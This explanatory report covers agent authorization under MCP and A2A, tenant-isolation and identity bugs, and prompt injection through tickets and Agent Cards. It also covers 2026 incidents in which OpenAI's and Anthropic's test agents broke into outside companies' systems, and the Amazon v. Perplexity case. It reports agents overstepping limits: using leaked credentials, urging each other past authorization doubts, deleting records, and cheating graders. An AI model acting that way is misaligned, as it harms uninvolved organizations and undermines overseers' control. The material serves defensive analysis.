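The Model Context Protocol (MCP) server must reject tokens meant for any other service, and it must not pass on the token it received. If it needs data from another company, the protocol's *Security Considerations* requires it to use a separate token from that company's authorization server. A token leaked from one service then can't be used at the next. As in the pump-housing example, though, the second token doesn't have to identify the person who made the original request.

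The client also needs an identity before it can request a token. Traditionally, somebody registers it in advance with each authorization server. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity software for agents, points out that this means a separate registration for each agent at each partner. A hypothetical company with 20 agents and 30 partners would need 600 registrations. Under MCP, the preferred method for a client without a registration is now to use as its identifier a web address where the authorization server can look up its details. This shows that the client belongs to whoever controls the address, but the authorization server still has to decide whether to trust them.

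The July version tightened several other checks. One client may use many MCP servers, each with its own authorization server, and an attacker who controls one of those authorization servers could try to trick the client into handing over a login code from another. Clients must now check that each reply names the authorization server they expected. A client may still proceed if the name is missing and the server never declared that it would include it. The protocol's maintainers plan to close this gap in a later version. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these changes apply long-standing OAuth practice to clients that deal with many organizations at once.

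These checks protect only servers that use them. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), a vendor's article, reports that Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet in May 2026, and that 40.55% of them, or about 3,230, exposed tools without authentication. Some presumably offer public information and don't need a login, so this isn't a count of security flaws. But the protocol also allows a server to expose private records without authentication.

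The Model Context Protocol also leaves consent to the application's developers. Its overview tells them to get the user's explicit approval before calling any tool, but says the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles". Under the July rules, however, a server can no longer ask the user a question unless it is handling a request from the user's application.

MCP also lets an agent start with narrow permissions and ask for more when a server refuses a request. This could avoid the kind of "Allow All" grant that the Vercel employee gave Context.ai. But under the specification, the client should include the scopes it requested earlier in each new request, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. The token's permissions can therefore become broad over a long job.

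### Agent2Agent

Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) counts more than 150 supporting organizations. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026, and a minor update followed in May. In August the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

A2A assumes that the purchasing agent cannot see which AI model the sales agent uses, what tools it has or how it plans its work. The purchasing agent reads the sales agent's Agent Card, a file, published at a standard web address, that lists the sales agent's skills, where to send requests and how to log in. It then sends a message, and the sales agent normally opens a task with an ID that both can use to follow the work.

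If the supplier signs the card, the purchasing agent can confirm that it came from the supplier's domain and that nobody has altered it. A dishonest supplier can also sign its own card, and the second part of Ghumare's guide stresses that a company must still decide whether to give work to the card's owner.

The card can also be dangerous to read, because its text goes into the purchasing agent's AI model. Ghumare relays two kinds of attack described by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one, a copy of a trusted card directs requests to a different address. A signature check can catch this if the agent knows whose key to expect. In the other, the card's descriptions contain instructions aimed at the agent reading it, and a signature check cannot catch these if the card's owner wrote them.

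Once work begins, A2A requires an authorization check on every operation. A customer's agent should be able to list only the tasks it is authorized to see, and knowing a task's number should not be enough to open it. But each agent's operator decides who may do what, and A2A requests carry little information for making that decision. AGNTCY notes that they have no standard field naming the skill the caller wants. The sales agent has to work out from ordinary text whether "bring the March delivery forward" is a new order or a change to an old one. An MCP request, by contrast, names the tool, so security software can allow or block it by name.

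A2A 1.0 also lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorization. If the carrier's agent needs approval for a more expensive truck, it can pause its task and ask the sales agent, which can pause its own task and pass the request back until it reaches the buyer. The protocol does not define what the buyer's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. Under the current draft, an agent must not assume that an approval covers later messages about the same task unless its own rules, the issuer of the approval or an extension allows it. Ghumare adds that any password or token the buyer supplies should not pass through the chain, because every agent in between could read it.

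| Question | MCP, July 2026 version | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is calling? | Optional check; if used, an OAuth token issued for that server | Login method listed on the agent's card |
| Who is on the other end? | The server points the client to its authorization server, whose replies the client checks | A card that the owner may sign |
| Is this action allowed? | The request names a tool; the server sets the scopes it needs | The receiving agent interprets the text and applies its operator's rules |
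| What does a person's approval cover? | Scopes, plus whatever the application asks the user to approve | Not defined by the protocol |
| Is the content safe to act on? | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |

### Asana: the right user, the wrong company's data

Asana, which makes software for planning and tracking work, released an MCP server on May 1, 2025 so that customers could ask AI applications questions about their projects. Customers relied on the server to keep each tenant's data separate, but a bug, apparently present from the first day, could expose one tenant's data to another.

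Asana found the bug on June 4, took the server offline and corrected the code. UpGuard (2025), a security company, quotes Asana's notice to customers, which warned that the bug could have exposed information from their accounts to other Asana MCP users. This could include projects, teams and tasks, within the limits of the other user's permissions. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that Asana has more than 130,000 paying customers and told BleepingComputer that the bug affected roughly 1,000 customers.

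Asana said that the exposure did not result from hacking, and UpGuard found no sign that anyone had viewed another company's data. But a user who asked an AI application for a summary of late projects might not notice that one of them belonged to a different company. Asana offered customers logs and asked them to review what they had obtained through the server and delete anything that was not theirs. This left part of the search for exposed data to the companies that might have received it.

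Customers had to wait 12 days for an explanation. Asana described the June 5 shutdown as "maintenance" in its status messages, which IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) reproduces. It first mentioned a bug in those messages on June 16, the day it notified customers. The server returned on June 17, and Asana made each customer reconnect manually so that nobody would resume using it without knowing about the problem.

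Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, Lyons noted in The Register, so developers of other MCP servers could not check their own code for the same mistake. Asana has since released a second version of the server, whose tokens work only on that server, and planned to shut down the first in May 2026. This limits what a thief could do with a stolen token, but it would not stop a server from returning the wrong company's data to a legitimate user.

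Keeping tenants apart takes more care under the July 2026 version of MCP, which removes the sessions that servers could use to track a connection in earlier versions. Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) suggests that a server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, should give it a reference number, which the AI model includes in later requests. The server has to check each time that the basket belongs to the caller. If it accepts the number alone as permission, anyone who obtains the number can open the basket.

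Akamai, a security vendor, says the new version ends MCP session hijacking but warns that poorly secured references of this kind could give outsiders access to customer data. Nothing published about Asana's bug links it to sessions, but a developer who forgets this check could cause the same kind of exposure.

### ServiceNow: the wrong user

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run IT support and other internal services. A flaw in its virtual agent, a chatbot that handles employees' requests, became public in January 2026 as CVE-2025-12420. The agent too readily accepted an outside claim about who was asking, so it could treat an outsider as a genuine user. This differs from the Asana flaw, which could give a genuine user the wrong data. ServiceNow has repaired the flaw in its virtual agent.

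As with Exchange Online in 2023, the software that received a claim about someone's identity did not adequately verify it. The companies using the virtual agent relied on that check, because anything the agent then did for the supposed user would appear in their records as that user's own request.

If an agent accepts an impostor's false identity, the possible harm depends on what the agent can do. A chatbot that only explains how to reset a password would give an impostor little. If the chatbot can also change records or pass tasks to other agents, the impostor can misuse those powers, and the other agents receive the request from a chatbot they have good reason to recognize.

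### Why a genuine agent can send a harmful message

Repairing the login checks does not stop harmful messages that really do come from the supplier's sales agent. AI models receive both instructions and information as text, so an outsider can write something that the model should treat as information but instead follows as an instruction. This is called prompt injection.

Suppose a subcontractor's message to the sales agent says that all open orders should go to a different warehouse. An employee would probably realize that the subcontractor has no authority over the manufacturer's orders. The sales agent might miss this and send the purchasing agent a request to confirm the new address. The purchasing agent would receive a properly authenticated request from a supplier it deals with every week. It would be less able than the sales agent to spot the problem, because it never received the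 subcontractor's message.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a failure of authorization, a variant of the confused deputy problem in which an outsider's text causes an agent to act with the user's authority. They argue that before an agent acts, the system needs to check both who gave it permission and where the content that prompted the action came from. Permission alone is not enough because a user may properly allow an agent to read an email inbox, for example, but almost anyone can send a message to it.

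Researchers at Cato Networks, a security company, demonstrated the problem in June 2025 with Atlassian's MCP server, which connects AI applications to the company's support and project software. As Willison (2025) summarizes it, an outsider submitted a support ticket containing hidden instructions, and an employee's AI application processed the ticket with the employee's permissions. The instructions could make the application alter internal records or copy private data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. Willison, a software developer, calls such cases the "lethal trifecta", meaning that the agent has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send information out.

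No customer lost data in this demonstration. Atlassian told customers that it was assessing the risks, suggested precautions and described the use of MCP clients with its products as "a customer-elected action". Customers do choose whether to use these clients, but choosing a reputable one does not remove the risk, because a support desk has to accept text from outsiders and its staff need access to internal records to answer.

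Surapani and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which injected text influenced whether AI applications called outside services or disclosed data. These experiments show that an attack is possible under particular conditions, but they do not measure how often attackers succeed against working businesses. Good test results can also mislead, because an agent that ignores 100 planted instructions but has permission to redirect every order could still do serious damage if it follows the next one. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that tests should examine which unauthorized actions an agent could still take, as well as what it did.

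### Limiting what a trusted agent can change

One defence is to decide in advance what each source may influence. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant must send a report to an approved recipient. It can get the recipient's address from a trusted directory, but the directory has no authority to approve other recipients. Similarly, the purchasing agent could accept the sales agent's information about stock levels and delivery dates without letting it change the warehouse address. This defence applies Christianson's idea of narrow trust to the contents of a message.

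Some experimental systems enforce such limits outside the AI model. One, Zhou and Zhang's ToolFence, checks where the sensitive values in a request came from before the request goes ahead. With such a rule, the purchasing agent could use a warehouse address from the manufacturer's own records but not one from a supplier's message. Another system, Bounded Agents, keeps a budget and a history of the agent's actions so it can refuse combinations of actions that break its rules. If the agent may order up to 500 housings at a time, a budget could stop it from placing 20 such orders in an afternoon.

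These checks depend on accurate records of where information came from, which are hard to get across a company boundary. The manufacturer cannot see what the sales agent read before it wrote its message. The safest course is to treat everything from the sales agent as outside content, even when its login is valid. This will sometimes block a legitimate request. If the manufacturer really has asked the supplier to use a different warehouse, somebody will have to confirm the change with the buyer, which will take up some of the time saved by using agents.

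Permission can also go out of date while agents work. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may continue a delegated task after the agent that assigned it has changed plans. If the buyer cancels the order for the pump housings after the sales agent has booked the truck, the carrier may still send the truck unless its agent rechecks the order first.

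## AI agents that entered other companies' systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents in their security tests had left their test environments and entered the systems of companies that had given them no access. Companies that lost data through Drift, by contrast, had chosen to connect it to their accounts. In October, the startup Cathedral reported that its agents had entered Anthropic's business systems.

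| | OpenAI's test agents | Anthropic's test agents | Cathedral's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the task | OpenAI | Anthropic, using exercises from its contractor Irregular | Cathedral |
| Who ran the environment | OpenAI | Irregular supplied it | Cathedral |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, the main victim | Anthropic, months later | Anthropic noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it |
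| Who told the victims | OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 whose agents they were | Anthropic contacted three organizations on July 27 and reached two | Cathedral; date not published |
| Who accepted responsibility | OpenAI acknowledged its models' role and the signals it had missed | Anthropic, for the fixes | Disputed |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents that broke into its systems were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Both ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, because the test is meant to measure everything a model can do.

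The agents concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Between July 11 and July 13 they got into parts of its production systems and copied private data and code. They began with ordinary Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet. One agent found 14 that worked and shared them with the others.

Other services besides Hugging Face also accepted such credentials. In an update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. They used one to relay their traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two. The agents also worked from an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put online without a login. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that Hugging Face amended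 its report to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and advised users to replace their access tokens. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model had produced them or who was running it. It reported the break-in to law enforcement. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use a freely available model on its own computers instead.

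OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to look at their test agents. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and warned Hugging Face. It replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. This helped the two companies realize they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

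### The warnings before July

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27 an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed its security tests on July 7, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

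OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant the agents' earlier activity was. It concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response. Hindsight is a reasonable defence for May, when one team had seen something odd, but a weaker one for July, when OpenAI knew that agents under test had taken over one of its services and restarted the tests within two days.

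OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the agents' behaviour mainly to their training and the test itself. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have no solution. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Many agents had already got the right answer by cheating but kept going because they expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

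At least one agent noted in its written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside its task and that an attack would be unauthorized. It paused, and then another agent, which also had no authorization to enter Hugging Face, told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. As a result, a chain of agents can act as if it has permission when none of them was ever given it.

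OpenAI commissioned a separate analysis from the independent research organizations METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune (2026), it asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13. That period includes the break-in but not the warnings in May and June or the week when OpenAI worked out what had happened. In August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the break-in.

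OpenAI also reported that its models can be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. This matters to ChatGPT users, but it did not protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI had tested the models without that software and those instructions.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed "there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The article says the incident will probably still raise questions about liability and disclosure. Delangue could speak only for Hugging Face. The people whose exposed credentials the agents used also had a stake, as did the owners of the four other services, whom OpenAI promised to notify.

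### A valid credential without any delegation

In the Drift and Context.ai cases, someone had delegated access to a vendor and an intruder abused it. The victims could have granted less access, or revoked it once they heard of a problem. Hugging Face could do neither, because neither it nor the users whose credentials the agents found had ever granted OpenAI's test agents any access. OpenAI had a customer relationship with Hugging Face, but the agents were not relying on it.

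Suppose the buyer in the pump-housing example accidentally publishes its password for the supplier's portal, and an unrelated company's test agent finds the password and uses it to place an order. As with any impersonation, the supplier's records would show only an order from the buyer. But here the buyer could not identify the agent either, so the supplier would not know whom to contact.

A valid credential shows which account it opens, but not who is using it or for whom. Hugging Face did not learn this until July 20, a week after the intrusion ended. It found out only because the operator was a company that investigated its own agents and came forward, which a criminal would not have done.

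Tokens that name both a user and an agent, which South recommends for delegation, would not have solved this, because an agent that finds a working bearer credential can use it without identifying itself. The service would have to refuse credentials whose holder cannot prove ownership, or find exposed credentials before an agent does and cancel them. Even then, Hugging Face would have been only partly protected, because the agents also exploited flaws in its software.

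### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 23 it stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By July 24 it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which a model had entered a real organization's systems.

All three incidents happened in exercises from Irregular, a contractor that builds security tests for AI models. The model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and says neither firm knew about the open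 connection. It does not explain what each had expected the other to do.

This resembles the gap at Microsoft in 2023, when the mail team assumed that a library did the whole token check. Here the assumption crossed a company boundary, and the organizations that paid for it had no connection with the test:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target Irregular had chosen. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
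- Claude Mythos 5 got into a security company that it had not set out to attack. Harmful software that it published during the test ran on 15 outside systems, one of which belonged to that company.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions and might never have found out without the review. Hugging Face, by contrast, had detected its intruder within days.

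Anthropic attributed the incidents to many factors but wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It also listed precautions that each firm could have taken, such as checking the connections before the tests and watching the logs during them. In a shorter public statement, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other*, a spokesperson for Irregular thanked Anthropic for its transparency and looked forward to more work together. Both firms said in the article that they were still investigating. According to the newspaper's own summary, Irregular gave the models internet access because of the misunderstanding. That account puts more of the fault on the contractor than Anthropic's did. How the two firms would share any liability probably depends on their contract.

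### Anthropic revises its explanation

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. It said that the models had been told they were in a simulation, and so arguably had good reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. It also contrasted its case with OpenAI's, in which the models had forced their way out.

In September Anthropic partly withdrew that explanation. It now found that the models had pursued their task recklessly and had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. It regretted using what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed. Its summary of the Opus 4.7 case now also mentioned that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

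The change is based on experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs, altered the evidence they saw and watched what they did next. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped on its own in the original run continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

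Opus 4.7 mistook access for permission. It recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the model could reach it and the names matched. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its first search had missed a batch of records, which SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic found while gathering material for METR. METR is to investigate all four incidents. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious, and Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected. METR's agreement initially runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers staff interviews and records from outside the period of the incidents. On paper, those terms are much broader than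 the one-week window OpenAI set.

Anthropic still believes that none of the four break-ins would have happened if the environments had been sealed. This is probably right, but sealing them would not remove the behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

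According to the same article, Anthropic's security drive earlier in the year missed tests, "third-party evaluations above all". When outside testers use its unreleased models without the usual safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, and to monitor the test as it runs. Testers should also tell the model what it must not do, such as use the internet. If they only tell it that it has no internet access, and that turns out to be false, as it did at Irregular, the model has no instruction to stay offline.

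### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the Washington Post reported on a draft by Cathedral, a company that sells AI security tools to businesses and the US government. The draft described how Cathedral's agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and saw meeting records, salary details and staff messages about advanced models. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting body, had founded Cathedral months earlier.

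Unlike Hugging Face, Anthropic had invited outsiders to test its security, within limits. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, says the test fell under Anthropic's programme for people who look for flaws and report them. Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the programme's rules, failing to disclose everything it had done inside Anthropic's systems and exaggerating the risk to national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to the bare minimum, as good research practice requires. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story, reports both positions.

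Many of the facts are undisputed. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not touched customers' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI code or its model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. This is compatible with the 12-hour figure, which could cover only the successful route rather than the whole effort.

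*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before the startup reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. That is better than most of the companies in the token thefts did. But the quote doesn't show how much activity went unnoticed, and agents can copy a great deal in a day.

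Cathedral called its findings a wake-up call for American companies. It had a commercial reason to do so, and its access to salary records does not show that it could have reached the models. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better, though he said every company struggles with the applications it connects to its systems. Anthropic switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it, and told federal officials about the incident.

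Anthropic's programme has a rule that addresses the question Hugging Face could not answer in July. As of June 2026, Anthropic required researchers to create any accounts with a special email address from HackerOne, which hosts the programme, and to label their work with their HackerOne name. If an invited tester complies, a company can tell the tester from an attacker. Anthropic's complaint, as reported, was too general to show whether Cathedral broke this rule or another one.

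Anthropic can give people permission to test its own systems, but the software that let Cathedral in came from other companies. Nobody has named those companies or reported whether they had agreed to a test. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity also centers on whether one party's permission is enough when an agent enters another party's system.

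## Amazon v. Perplexity: whose permission an agent needs

Amazon is suing the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops on Amazon through customers' accounts, with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. In August 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Perplexity at an early stage of the case, but it did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough.

The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional part of Comet, a web browser that Perplexity released in 2025. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) explains how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer, much like Google Chrome. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the pages in the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

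### Amazon's complaint

Browsers usually send each website a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example in this string, and limit them to the public parts of the site. Amazon complained that Comet's agent worked inside customers' accounts without identifying itself.

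In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Chrome. By Kaba's account, the dispute began in November 2024, when an earlier Perplexity feature bought goods for customers through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the companies had reached terms. Amazon noticed Comet's agent in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours a new version of Comet got past the block. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the user-agent string to evade the block.

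Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). Both are mainly laws against hacking. To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, which includes any computer used in interstate commerce, without authorization or beyond what it was authorized to do. Amazon also has to show that Perplexity obtained information and that the losses came to at least $5,000 within a year. The California law applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes such access. In its complaint, Amazon compared Perplexity to a burglar who uses "code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in MLex, *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser*, 2025).

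Kaba argued that the agent might miss the best price or delivery option, and cited reports that outsiders could manipulate Comet through prompt injection. Amazon also has commercial reasons to object. It has spent billions of dollars designing a shopping experience that an agent largely bypasses, and it launched its own AI agents in 2025.

Perplexity replied that the Assistant is software with no intent, so its actions on Amazon are the customer's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without anyone accusing Apple of entering Amazon's computers. Amazon had sent its pages to the customer's computer, and Perplexity's servers had seen only screenshots. Amazon objected that Perplexity's servers were directing the Assistant, whereas Safari does not decide what to do next on a shopping site.

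### Three earlier cases

Amazon relied most heavily on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page. During a promotion, it had messages sent to its users' friends within Facebook, with the users' consent. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and tried to block it, but Power carried on. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held Power liable under the CFAA for continuing after the letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the ruling as allowing a platform to revoke an outside company's access even if the platform's users have agreed to it.

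However, the court thought that before the letter arrived, Power could reasonably have taken the users' consent as permission to enter Facebook's computers. That consent was therefore arguably enough until Facebook objected.

The other two cases narrowed the CFAA. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they take information from parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not when they use information open to them for a bad purpose. A shipping clerk who is allowed to look up any order does not break this law by looking one up for a competitor, though the clerk may well break others. The Court also described access as entering a computer system or part of one, and Perplexity based its defence on that definition.

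In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data from a website is not access "without authorization". That ruling is of limited help to Perplexity, because Comet's agent worked behind a customer's password. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that a lower court later found hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

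### The district court sides with Amazon

With its complaint, Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to keep the agent out while the case continued. At a hearing in March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney leaned towards Amazon but indicated it was a close call. On March 9 she granted the injunction, which barred the agent from the password-protected parts of the store, and declined to make Amazon post a bond.

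Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She required both the user's permission and Amazon's, much as the court had in *Power Ventures*. She also accepted that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 detecting and blocking Comet.

The order was short, and Kieran McCarthy, a commentator on internet law, had called it "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents, as he recalls in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The order never took effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). Chesney gave Perplexity a week to seek a delay, and on March 17 the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

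### The appeals court asks who entered

On August 4 a three-judge panel cancelled the injunction. The judges held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not matter whether Amazon had given permission. They did not say that Chesney was wrong about permission.

The opinion reached that result in three steps:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it cannot be the one that gains access.
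2. Perplexity could still have used that tool to enter. But only the browser on the customer's computer communicated with Amazon's servers. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entering.
3. The customer was therefore the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The panel added that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and that courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity's access was unauthorized, customers who asked for it could be guilty of helping, and the panel doubted that Congress had meant to criminalize people for using a shopping assistant. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

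*Power Ventures* is still good law, because the judges in that case assumed that Power had entered Facebook's computers and considered only whether it was authorized to. According to the law firm ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the new question is who entered the computers, rather than whether the entry was authorized.

The panel's concern for customers is persuasive, but its test depends heavily on where the software runs. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own data centre, the agent could still buy the same toaster for the same customer in the same way. Perplexity's computers would then contact Amazon's directly, however, and the panel's main reason for its decision would no longer apply. Most of Amazon's objections, such as missed delivery options and the lack of identification, apply equally to both designs. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party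 Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the ruling as potentially giving AI developers only some protection.

The panel left open the possibility of a different result if a company exercised more control over its agent, but did not say how much control would change the result. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's analysis, warned in comments on the analysis that courts could rule inconsistently and that companies could spend heavily to learn where the limit is. He pointed to a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against the supplier of software that ticket brokers used to buy up scarce seats, although the brokers probably ran the software themselves.

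On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused on September 10, leaving the panel's ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The lawsuit continued in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. It accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The panel decided on the record it had, so if Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers did more than that record showed, the question of access would be open again.

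### Must an agent identify itself?

Amazon's terms require an agent to identify itself, but no court in this case has held that the law does. The panel noted that its ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating its customers' access through such terms. Contract law determines whether those terms also bind the agent's maker.

Amazon has a good reason to want agents labeled, because an unlabeled agent in a customer's session is impersonating the customer, and Amazon cannot easily treat the two differently. Perplexity had an equally practical reason to refuse, since a label would have let Amazon block the Assistant altogether. Vendors have little reason to build agents that identify themselves as long as sites usually block the ones that do.

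A user-agent string is also weak evidence because the software supplies it and nobody signs it, so it may identify cooperative agents but will not expose a dishonest one. A site can sometimes block an agent that doesn't label itself. In September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, which Amazon said does not identify itself either. Constantin reports that Amazon also accused Muse of appearing to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant cannot see passwords, which stay in secure storage.

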